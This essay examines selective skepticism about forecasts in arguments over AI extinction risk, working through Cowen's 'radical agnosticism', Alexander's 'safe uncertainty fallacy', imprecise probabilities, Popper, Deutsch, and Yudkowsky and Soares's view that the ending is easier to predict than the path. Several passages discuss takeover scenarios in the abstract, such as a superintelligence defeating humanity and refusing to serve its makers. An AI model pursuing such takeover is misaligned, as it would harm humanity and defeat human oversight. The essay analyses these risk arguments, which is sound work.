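# Selective skepticism about predictability in arguments over AI risk

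## What selective skepticism about forecasts is

Forecast skepticism is the view that nobody can predict a given kind of future event well enough to justify confident belief or action. Everyone takes this view of some forecasts, such as a forecast of the weather in Lisbon on a given day nine years from now. Selective skepticism means applying that view to predictions one dislikes but not to comparable predictions one accepts, without a reason for the difference. It takes two opposite forms in arguments over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity.

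An optimist who is selectively skeptical about forecasts says that nobody can predict where AI will lead, so it will be fine. The optimist dismisses the forecast of disaster as speculation but accepts the forecast of safety, often without anyone noticing that it is also a forecast. The writer Scott Alexander saw this reasoning in the economist Tyler Cowen's essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) and named it in the title of his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

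Some pessimists claim both that nobody can predict what a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) will do and that it will kill us. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says of such systems that "we cannot predict it" in the Digital Disruption podcast interview *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All*, where he also stands by a 99.99% probability of human extinction within a century. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a more careful version, that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it.

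Whether either line of thought contradicts itself depends on which event the speaker means, over what period, and on what evidence. Checking this requires a few terms from probability.

### Basic terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Alexander's credence that AI would cause human extinction was 33% when he replied to Cowen. Other people's credences vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% for Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

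Someone who thinks the evidence does not support a single number can instead hold a credence range, such as 1% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of whether the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone's confidence in this is 0.75, it is unclear why it should not be 0.75001. The article compares a person with a range to a committee whose members each hold one exact probability, with the range running from the lowest figure to the highest. In an interview that Fortune reported, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, gave a very wide range for the chance of AI taking control from humans, "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". He then gave 10% to 20% as a "wild guess".

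A wide probability range is still more precise than a vague phrase. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the unusually accurate forecasters known as superforecasters, complained at a conference about experts who call something "a distinct possibility". The phrase can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so nobody can hold the expert to a figure. A person who says "between 20% and 80%" has at least ruled out 5%.

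Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them happen. Tetlock pairs calibration with resolution, the ability to tell apart the events that will happen from those that won't. Calibration is easy to achieve without resolution. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Both properties can be measured only over many forecasts, so nobody can check them on a single forecast of human extinction.

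A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The estimate can depend entirely on which set is chosen. Astral Codex Ten counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, for a base rate of about 0%. It also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species in the human line succeeded an earlier one and, according to the blog, wiped it out, for a base rate of about 100%. Superintelligence arguably belongs in both sets.

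Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Others use such terms differently. Axios notes that some people who talk of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because any catastrophe caused by loss of control over AI is also caused by AI advances. A person who gave both answers would be contradicting themselves,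 but different people answered the two questions.

A benign outcome is a future in which people build advanced AI and it leaves humanity no worse off overall, which requires much more than avoiding catastrophe.

### The complement test

If the evidence shows only that the probability of catastrophe lies between 1% and 50%, then the probability of no catastrophe lies between 50% and 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that the top of the range for an event equals one minus the bottom of the range for its not happening. The two ranges are therefore always equally wide, here 49 percentage points, so nobody can be more ignorant about catastrophe than about its absence.

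This person would contradict themselves if they dismissed catastrophe as unknowable and also claimed to be 95% confident that it won't happen. Being 95% confident means giving catastrophe a 5% chance, but the range went up to 50%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99% sure that AI will cause a catastrophe gives a 1% chance of avoiding one, so they can't also say the outcome is wide open.

The test still allows people to consider one outcome more likely than the other. Someone whose range is 1% to 50% can say that avoiding catastrophe is at least as likely as suffering one, since that holds for every figure in the range. Hinton's 10% to 20% implies an 80% to 90% chance that AI does not take over. But ignorance alone gives no reason to favour either outcome. Hinton's wider bounds of 1% and 99% imply the same bounds for the opposite outcome, so they favour neither side.

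Axios quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and he includes his own figure. In the same article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun also calls any guess a wild one, yet he judges doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is a forecast even without a number, because it sets an upper limit on the probability of doom. LeCun is being selective only if he exempts his own forecast from what he says about guesses.

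Passing the complement test gets an optimist only as far as "no catastrophe", which includes futures in which humanity survives and stays in control but is poorer, less free or more miserable than before. If the person who puts no catastrophe at 50% to 99% also thinks that three in four non-catastrophic futures would be benign, the probability of a benign outcome is 37.5% to about 74%. Without an argument for that share or another, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

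The researchers who answered the 2023 survey mostly kept these possibilities apart. About 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, puts humanity's chance of surviving the century above 80% and the likely value of the future, given survival, below 10% of the best that is feasible. That standard is much stricter than "no worse off", since a future at 10% of the best feasible might still be wonderful by present standards. The essay therefore isn't evidence that a benign outcome is unlikely, but it does illustrate how much remains to argue about even if we assume survival.

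### Differences that justify unequal treatment

People often doubt one forecast and accept another for good reasons. Four such reasons come up repeatedly in arguments over AI.

The two forecasts may answer different questions. In the abstract of *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims a formal proof of unpredictability, but only for the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives. Nobody can predict those "precisely and consistently", he argues, even knowing the system's final goals. His 99.99% is a forecast of the final outcome, and he argues for it separately, on the grounds that companies are close to building superintelligence, nobody knows how to control one, and keeping it safe forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. That argument may well be too weak to justify 99.99%, but because he has one, the simple charge of inconsistency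 fails. In a milder example, *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), separates whether AI will transform society from whether the transformation will help or harm, since someone can be sure it will happen without knowing if it will be good.

Confidence about one forecast and skepticism about another can be consistent if the two cover different time horizons. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee said on television that the human species might not be here in five years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, flatly predicted that this would not happen by 2030. A person can agree with him and still call the year 2100 unforeseeable. If, for illustration, the risk of extinction were a constant 0.5% a year, the total risk would be about 2% over four years and about 31% over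 seventy-five. This defence does not work for someone who calls catastrophe by 2100 unknowable but is confident that all will be well in 2100.

One forecast may have much more evidence behind it than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the weight of evidence, meaning how much there is, from its balance, meaning which way it points, and illustrates the difference with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, so it is reasonable to give a figure for red and decline to give one for blue.

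In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) makes a complaint of this sort. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Gold replied that nobody has observed such an event and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. A person who says this can still trust a forecast of next year's electricity demand, because there are decades of figures on demand.

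But the urn also shows the limit of this defence. The chance of drawing a marble that is not blue is anywhere from one third to one, a range as wide as the one for blue. Evidence about whether an event will happen is also evidence about whether it won't, so a lack of data on extinction is as much a reason to doubt an estimate of 0.01% as one of 10%. An optimist can reply that the existing evidence favours survival, but weighing the evidence this way is itself forecasting.

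Finally, one statement may be about what to believe and the other about what to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he does not really know how worried he ought to be. He nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly because he did not know and partly because the stakes are so high. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. A person can consistently be unsure of the odds and sure that more people should study them. Somebody equally unsure of the odds might oppose slowing AI down because the harm from delay is certain. Policies still depend partly on beliefs about the odds, however, since a risk must be at least 0.1% for anyone to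 reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

### Strong and weak skepticism

People who say they are skeptical of AI forecasts can mean two different things, and only one of them leaves them open to the charge of being selective. Fisher and Severini, writing about whether AI will transform society at all, call the two strong and weak skepticism.

Weak skeptics are willing to predict long-run technological change, but they think other people have the pace or the model wrong. The standard example is Theodore Modis, who has argued for years with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about the shape of technological progress. Kurzweil extrapolates exponential growth, while Modis thinks many of the same trends follow S-curves, which climb steeply and then level off.

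Strong skeptics hold that nobody can make meaningful predictions about long-run technological change, or at least that such predictions deserve less attention than short- and medium-term ones. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden as a strong skeptic and the economist Daron Acemoglu as close to one. Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's economic impact to ten years and expressed doubt about forecasts beyond that.

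Strong skepticism is the kind that people can apply selectively. Because it is a general claim, it covers the long-run forecasts its holder likes as well as the ones its holder dislikes. Someone who says that nobody can foresee the effects of AI fifty years out cannot consistently say that those effects will be manageable. Acemoglu's position is consistent because the modest effects he predicts fall within his ten-year horizon. It would be inconsistent if he had also predicted modest effects in 2070.

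A weak skeptic makes no general claim that forecasting is impossible, so they can make forecasts without contradicting themselves. Modis rejects one curve and offers another, which is a rival forecast and can be wrong like any other. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%, though Modis had presented the 72% figure as notional. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, and can say why, is still a weak skeptic, because "weak" doesn't refer to how firmly a person rejects the idea of catastrophe.

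Skepticism about forecasts is selective when someone applies it strongly to the forecast of catastrophe but only weakly to their own view of what will happen instead.

### Disagreement, hypocrisy and isolated demands for rigor

Marcus and the people he criticises predict different things about 2030, which is ordinary disagreement and doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. People can also hold different standards of proof without being selective. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, describes one cluster of disputes as partly a matter of "different evidentiary standards". Someone who wants strong evidence for every long-run claim, including the comforting ones, is applying the same strict standard to all of them.

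Selective skepticism differs from hypocrisy, which concerns sincerity and conduct. An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone but keeps building it as fast as possible may be a hypocrite, yet the forecast can still be coherent. A selective skeptic may be sincere. Psychologists' experiments on motivated reasoning suggest that people scrutinise unwelcome claims harder than welcome ones without setting out to cheat.

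The idea closest to selective skepticism about forecasts is the isolated demand for rigor, which Alexander described in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the rancher's. But when he wants to deposit his takings in a bank and withdraw them later, he accepts, like everyone else, that things do keep their identity.

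Another of Alexander's characters is a Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. Economists bring him a study that finds a benefit, and he asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. When the study passes, he asks for a randomised trial, and when they run one, he worries about publication bias. Each request is sound, but when someone brings a statistically insignificant trend from six restaurants in Ohio that points the other way, he declares the matter closed.

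Selective skepticism about AI forecasts is a case of the same fault, in which only one side has to meet the standard of predictability. The comparison fits optimists best, since they usually raise unpredictability as an objection to someone else's forecast. Pessimists more often use it as a premise for arguing that nobody could control the AI, though the same premise may also undermine their conclusion.

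Exposing an inconsistency does not show which of the claims is false. Heraclitus could become consistent by either giving up his bank account or no longer stealing cows. The person who called the chance of catastrophe unknowable, somewhere between 1% and 50%, while feeling 95% sure of avoiding it has the same choice. They can produce evidence that lowers the top of the range to 5%, or they can lower their confidence to between 50% and 99%. Both positions are consistent, and only evidence about AI can favour one over the other. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Alexander thought that Cowen's reasoning was fallacious, but he also put the odds that humanity would survive at about two to one.

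## From "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine"

Cowen (2023) published his essay in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He starts from the thought that nearly all living Americans have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change, and that AI is about to end the second of these. His argument about the risk then runs in six steps:

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of such technologies.
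2. Arguing about AI at length creates an "illusion of predictability". It also makes people more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a society that hangs together.
3. Every specific future is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity.
4. The right response to people who predict a high risk is therefore "radical agnosticism".
5. Standing still is not an option, because the calm period is ending anyway.
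6. So "we should take the plunge".

Yet Cowen himself predicts a benign outcome over the same long run that he says nobody can foresee. He writes that, as far as technological change goes, "the good will considerably outweigh the bad". He also predicts that AI will very likely upset most people's settled arrangements, that the calm will probably end soon, that no international agreement to slow down is achievable, and that a society that does nothing may well gain nothing by it. Even calling extinction "a distant possibility" implies some upper limit on its probability, though he doesn't say what that limit is.

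Most of these forecasts are compatible with his agnosticism. Someone can expect AI to change a great deal without knowing what the changes will be, and the prospects for a treaty in the next few years are a short-term question. But his forecast that good will outweigh bad conflicts with his agnosticism, and he supports it mainly with history. He says the printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also led to the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps the Wars of Religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat".

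That example contains two claims, that people failed to foresee what printing would do and that it turned out well. The failure of foresight supports only agnosticism. The good result does give a reason for optimism, but anyone who uses it to predict how AI will turn out is forecasting from a track record. The failure of foresight was also only partial, because a shrewd observer in 1450 who could not have predicted Luther could still have predicted cheaper books and more readers.

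Psychological research gives some support to Cowen's claim that long argument misleads people. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The added detail had made the story more convincing. Cowen also jokes about a "nine-part argument", and each uncertain step does make a conclusion less likely. If a conclusion needs nine steps to be true and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 39% chance.

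But how far to correct an estimate for bias depends on how large the bias is, which Cowen doesn't say. Vivid stories of abundance can mislead in the same way. The multiplication also covers only one route to catastrophe, so if there are others, 39% is a minimum.

### Alexander's reply

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, where he named the safe uncertainty fallacy, Alexander noted that people had reasoned this way for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They said that nobody had any idea when it would come and concluded that it was far off. He pointed out that when nobody has any idea, the answer is sometimes "soon".

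His main example is a hundred-mile-long alien starship that astronomers spot approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not be a sensible reason to conclude that it was harmless.

The starship example shows that "unpredictable" doesn't mean "safe". But it is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be about AI, because much of the alarm comes from views most people already hold about what powerful strangers might do to them. An unlabelled parcel from an unknown sender is also unpredictable, and most people just open it. The two cases differ because of background knowledge about parcels and invaders, so the argument over AI has to be about which background knowledge applies.

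Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and he tried three. The first is that hardly anything ever threatens to wipe out humanity, but this depends on the choice of reference class. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its probability is about 1%. The third is that anything nobody can prove has no chance of being true.

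Alexander argues against the rule about proof with an example from the start of the Covid pandemic. As he tells it, doctors looked for studies of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people, found none, and told the public that there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. He accepts that a drug with no evidence behind it probably doesn't cure cancer, but only because experience with other substances shows that most don't.

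A lack of evidence counts against a claim only when we would probably have found that evidence if the claim were true. Nobody can have seen a superintelligence kill people before one has been built, however high the risk is.

Cowen calls extinction distant and has funded some AI safety research, so it is a little unfair to read his 2023 essay as treating unproven dangers as impossible. Alexander's complaint about the word "distant" is better. He asks whether it means 33%, which is his own estimate, or 5% to 10%, or 1%. He suspects that Cowen likes the word because it lets him admit that the risk isn't zero while telling readers not to worry, and that Cowen hasn't checked whether any one number would justify both.

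### How counting the options changes the answer

The idea that extinction is one future among a hundred is closest to what Cowen wrote. He says that AI risk is on a par with all the other distant possibilities and that this "simply should not impress you very much". Getting from that claim to a probability of 1% requires the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them.

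The rule works well for dice because everyone agrees that a die has six faces, and its symmetry is a positive reason to treat them alike. There is no agreed list of possibilities for the starship. If the options are that the aliens kill everyone or that they don't, the rule gives extinction a 50% chance. Alexander then lists other possibilities: the aliens want to study humanity, share their technology, buy uranium, or convert people to their religion, or they died long ago and the ship is empty. If the list has a hundred entries and only one is deadly, the rule gives 1%, and with two hundred entries it gives 0.5%, even though the astronomers have learned nothing new.

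The same trick can support the opposite conclusion. The aliens might kill everyone for fuel, out of fear, by accident, as a religious duty, or to clear the planet for building. Someone who lists ninety-nine such possibilities, adds "they leave us alone" as the hundredth, and treats them all as equally likely gets a 99% chance of extinction without knowing anything more about the aliens.

Philosophers have long known about this problem, and it doesn't depend on silly lists. Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes cubes of unknown size, with edges up to 2 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 centimetre is one half. But the volume can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is therefore one eighth. Someone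 who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer length to volume.

John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, tried to rescue it by limiting it to options that cannot be split into further options of the same kind. This works for dice but not for the future of AI, because anyone can split any scenario again by adding a date, a country or a motive.

Cowen's claim that every specific future is unlikely is true, but it proves very little, because extinction is an outcome that many specific futures share. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and people died out in thirty of them, each future would have a 1% chance and extinction would have a 30% chance. To show that extinction is unlikely, Cowen would need to argue that few futures include it or that those futures are especially improbable. His claim also applies to the futures he hopes for. One in which AI helps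 to prolong American dominance is as specific as most of the disasters.

Alexander makes a version of the same mistake at the end of his reply. He writes that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Suppose someone is totally uncertain about AI and considers three statements: that it will kill everyone, that it will make nearly everyone rich, and that it will change little. Alexander's rule gives each a probability of 50%, for a total of 150%. But at most one can be true, so the total can't exceed 100%. Alexander's objection to the hundred scenarios, that they may not be equally specific or equally likely, applies just as well to a list of two.

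He could reply that nobody is totally uncertain about those three statements, because anyone who understands them can see that they exclude one another. The words "bloxors" and "greeblic" have no known meaning, so "greeblic" could just as easily mean its opposite, and 50% is hard to improve on. That seems right, but it means the rule applies only to nonsense sentences. Once a person knows what a sentence means, they know something about how broad it is and what it rules out. If someone knows nothing more about AI than that extinction is possible, a credence range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% describes their ignorance better than 50% does.

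Alexander's case depends little on the 50% rule. His estimate for AI is 33%, and he says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot. He also writes that anyone who holds a figure other than 50% can't claim to have got it from uncertainty alone and must present a specific case. That is a fair requirement, and it should also apply to people who hold 50%.

### Advice for people who have to act anyway

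Cowen's essay looks stronger as advice about what to do. When Alexander quotes it, he leaves out the passage between the distant possibilities and the plunge, where Cowen raises the obvious objection himself. Cowen imagines readers asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. In his view, the quiet decades are ending with or without AI, so the useful question is whether people will "at least get something for our trouble".

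Read this way, the essay's argument doesn't depend on the claim that all will be well. When the long-run results of two options are unknown, a person can still sensibly choose the one with known near-term benefits. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues more generally that unknowable distant consequences shouldn't stop people from acting, and that societies should favour actions with large foreseeable benefits, above all those that sustain economic growth.

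Equal ignorance about two options doesn't make them equally risky. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 50% if a country races ahead with AI, and also somewhere between 1% and 50% if it goes slowly. Although the ranges are the same, racing ahead could raise the risk by as much as 49 percentage points or lower it by as much. Anyone who recommends racing needs a reason to think that the difference is small or favourable, or that the benefits justify racing even if it is riskier. Cowen's reasons are that AI could help with other threats to humanity's survival, that waiting would favour China, and that countries won't cooperate. These are worth debating, but they are all forecasts, so he can't also dismiss a worrier's forecast on the ground that "no one can foresee those futures".

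Cowen's point about standing still is also too weak to support his conclusion. Permanent stasis may well be impossible, but that doesn't rule out going slower or doing more safety work first. People who know they must someday fly in a plane nobody understands have a good reason to inspect it before departure. If catastrophe would end economic growth for good, then a principle that favours sustained growth is also a reason to do that safety work. Gowers, who until recently worried more about climate change than about AI, starts from much the same ignorance as Cowen and concludes that more people should study the risk.

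### Popper and Deutsch on knowledge nobody has yet

Cowen says that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull them away from worries about extinction. He doesn't explain the remark, but the philosopher Karl Popper did argue that the future is unpredictable, and his argument is much more precise than a list of inventions.

Popper set out this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws scholars can use to predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no one can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so no one can predict the future course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper supports on the logical ground that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. A person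 in 1900 who could have described in full how a transistor works would already have discovered it, rather than predicted its discovery.

Popper's argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that they depend on new knowledge. He explicitly left room for conditional predictions, such as what an economic theory implies will happen under certain conditions. The argument also leaves room for foreseeing that a discovery may come without knowing its details. In August 1939, when nobody yet knew how to build an atomic bomb, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that scientists would almost certainly soon achieve a nuclear chain reaction and that bombs might follow, though this was much less certain.

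Whether people will learn to control a superintelligence before they build one depends heavily on discoveries that no one has made. If Popper is right, no one can know enough to predict confidently that they will succeed or that they will fail. His argument supports making no prediction about the outcome, so it counts against Cowen's expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad as much as it counts against being nearly certain of doom.

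Popper's practical advice was closer to caution than to "We should take the plunge." He favoured piecemeal social engineering over sweeping plans to remake society, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a large change. Piecemeal reforms are small enough that people can check their results and undo their mistakes. A Popperian could still support AI companies that release slightly better systems every few months, since that is fairly piecemeal. But the case for doing so depends on people being able to correct the mistakes, which they couldn't do if a mistake caused extinction.

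The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, comes closer to supporting the optimists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he defines a prediction as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse follows from the theory of gravity, and a prophecy as a claim to know what nobody can know yet. One of his examples of prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson's belief in 1894 that scientists had already found the most important fundamental laws of physics. Physicists developed relativity and quantum theory within the next few decades.

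Deutsch applies the distinction to the survival of civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees had given civilisation no better than a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch objects that a player of Russian roulette can work out the odds from the number of chambers, but people's survival depends on ideas they have yet to have, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. The same objection would presumably apply to Alexander's 33% and to a figure of 1%.

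Deutsch also thinks that prophecy tends towards pessimism, because people can foresee problems but not the solutions that someone will later invent. This is a better argument than Cowen's remark that "boom" is easy to say, since it explains why long-range forecasts might be too gloomy overall. But new knowledge also creates unforeseen dangers. A forecaster in 1900 would have missed both antibiotics and nuclear weapons. To judge whether the surprises are good on balance, we have to look at the historical record, because unpredictability alone doesn't imply either answer.

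Deutsch's own optimism is the view that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, so people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, provided they find out how in time. He doesn't guarantee that they will, so his optimism is not a belief that things will turn out well. The safe uncertainty fallacy is a case of what he calls "blind optimism", which is acting as though one knew that the bad outcomes won't happen. He rejects both blind optimism and its opposite, the policy of avoiding everything that might be unsafe.

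### What Cowen has said since

Cowen had other reasons for calm besides unpredictability. In an interview given before GPT-4's release and excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never believed that AI would destroy the world because "I just don't see the evidence". He said the systems of the time predicted text and did not think or act on the physical world in a way that would let them destroy it. This is weak skepticism, a rival forecast supported by reasons. The usual objection is that the reasons concern the systems of one moment and need updating as the systems change. Soon after the essay, Cowen (2023) posted *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, a summary of another interview, in which he asked the worriers for a more convincing case and complained that they were too ready to empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

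By late 2025 Cowen was putting the demand for evidence first. A listener told him it was depressing to watch him and "people like Zvi" (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) talk past each other about AI risk, and asked what would help. Cowen answered on Conversations with Tyler (2025) that the worriers should put their arguments through peer review, as climate scientists had done. He had offered to referee papers for free and was still waiting for a call. He added that market prices don't support the worriers' view and that superforecasters mostly disagree with it, so the burden of proof is on the worriers.

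This avoids the safe uncertainty fallacy, because Cowen now points to evidence that the risk is low. But this argument is inconsistent with the essay. If nobody is good at predicting the medium-term effects of AI, then superforecasters and traders aren't either, and their lack of concern is no better as evidence than Alexander's alarm. Cowen could cite them just to show worriers that forecasters they respect disagree. If he treats their judgement as evidence, he has given up radical agnosticism, which improves his argument.

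He has also made medium-term forecasts. On The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that AI would not make the world very different within five years but would within ten to fifteen. His reason was that government, universities and other slow-changing sectors make up almost half the economy. He put the chance that China turns away from AI at 10%. Later in 2026 a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, and Cowen answered, "Not much." These forecasts don't badly contradict the essay, since he is predicting how fast AI will spread, not whether the results will be good.

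Cowen was less reserved in August 2026. The science writer Tom Chivers had explained that betting against the stock market made no sense for him because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone, in which case he couldn't collect. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replied that worriers should spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He wrote that few of them do, perhaps because they sense deep down that, despite some significant downsides, "it really won't be that bad after all", which he called "words to live by".

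The missing bets are weaker evidence than he suggests. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to sudden extinction and a 90% chance to an economic boom. Put options wouldn't pay out in either case, so not buying them is consistent with her beliefs. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well.

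Put options make sense for someone who expects markets to crash well before the catastrophe. Cowen thinks many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include such a crash and leave time to collect the profits. He may be right, but that is a forecast of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, and in 2023 he told people worried about AI that nobody could make such a forecast.

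## Predicting the ending without predicting the path

Pessimists can say both that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do and that it will kill everyone without contradicting themselves, because people often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in the introduction to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. In their view, forecasting well means finding the easy calls and not trying to predict the rest.

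Their examples are a lottery ticket and an ice cube. Nobody knows which numbers a buyer will choose or which will come up, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. If someone drops an ice cube into hot water, nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will melt.

Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, lists predictions that the book describes as easy calls, including that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it would not dutifully serve its makers, and that it would leave no survivors. The book treats how it would win as a hard call, so its long story about an AI named Sable taking over the world is only an illustration. The book also gives an example of an easy call that failed. Anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die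 when her airliner broke up about ten kilometres above Czechoslovakia in 1972, but she survived.

This way of reasoning is sound for lotteries and ice cubes. Whether it works for human extinction depends on what makes those endings predictable and whether the same holds for AI.

### Vinge's unwritable story

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with artificially boosted intelligence. As *Vinge's Law* recounts, he once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't show how a much smarter character thinks without being that smart.

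In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded" and wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He still said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected laws against it to fail because the competitive advantages of automation were too great. He was more careful about what would happen afterward. He predicted that the human era would end, but otherwise mostly listed possibilities, including human extinction.

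Yudkowsky (2007) attributed a stronger claim to Vinge's school, that the future after superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The usual argument for this claim uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability uses the same reasoning.

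Yudkowsky accepts that argument for the moves but not for the result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either. But he expects Kasparov to win because Kasparov is more skilled. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to reach the airport.

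LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes a thought experiment. Suppose you know little about chess and give each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves a 5% chance. Someone then replaces Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On every turn you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

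You can't infer who will win from being unable to predict an opponent's moves. You expect Deep Blue to win because you believe it chooses its moves in order to win. Similarly, a pessimist who says that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions has not yet given a reason to expect extinction. That reason has to come from something the pessimist claims to know about the superintelligence.

### What makes an ending predictable

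Some endings are predictable because many independent variations average out. Each of the more than 10²³ molecules in an ice cube moves erratically, but the overall flow of heat is extremely regular. Likewise, if someone tosses a thousand fair coins, the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads is about 99.9%. Averaging works only if the variations are reasonably independent. If the coins are glued to a board, all facing the same way, and someone tosses the board, they all come up heads or all come up tails.

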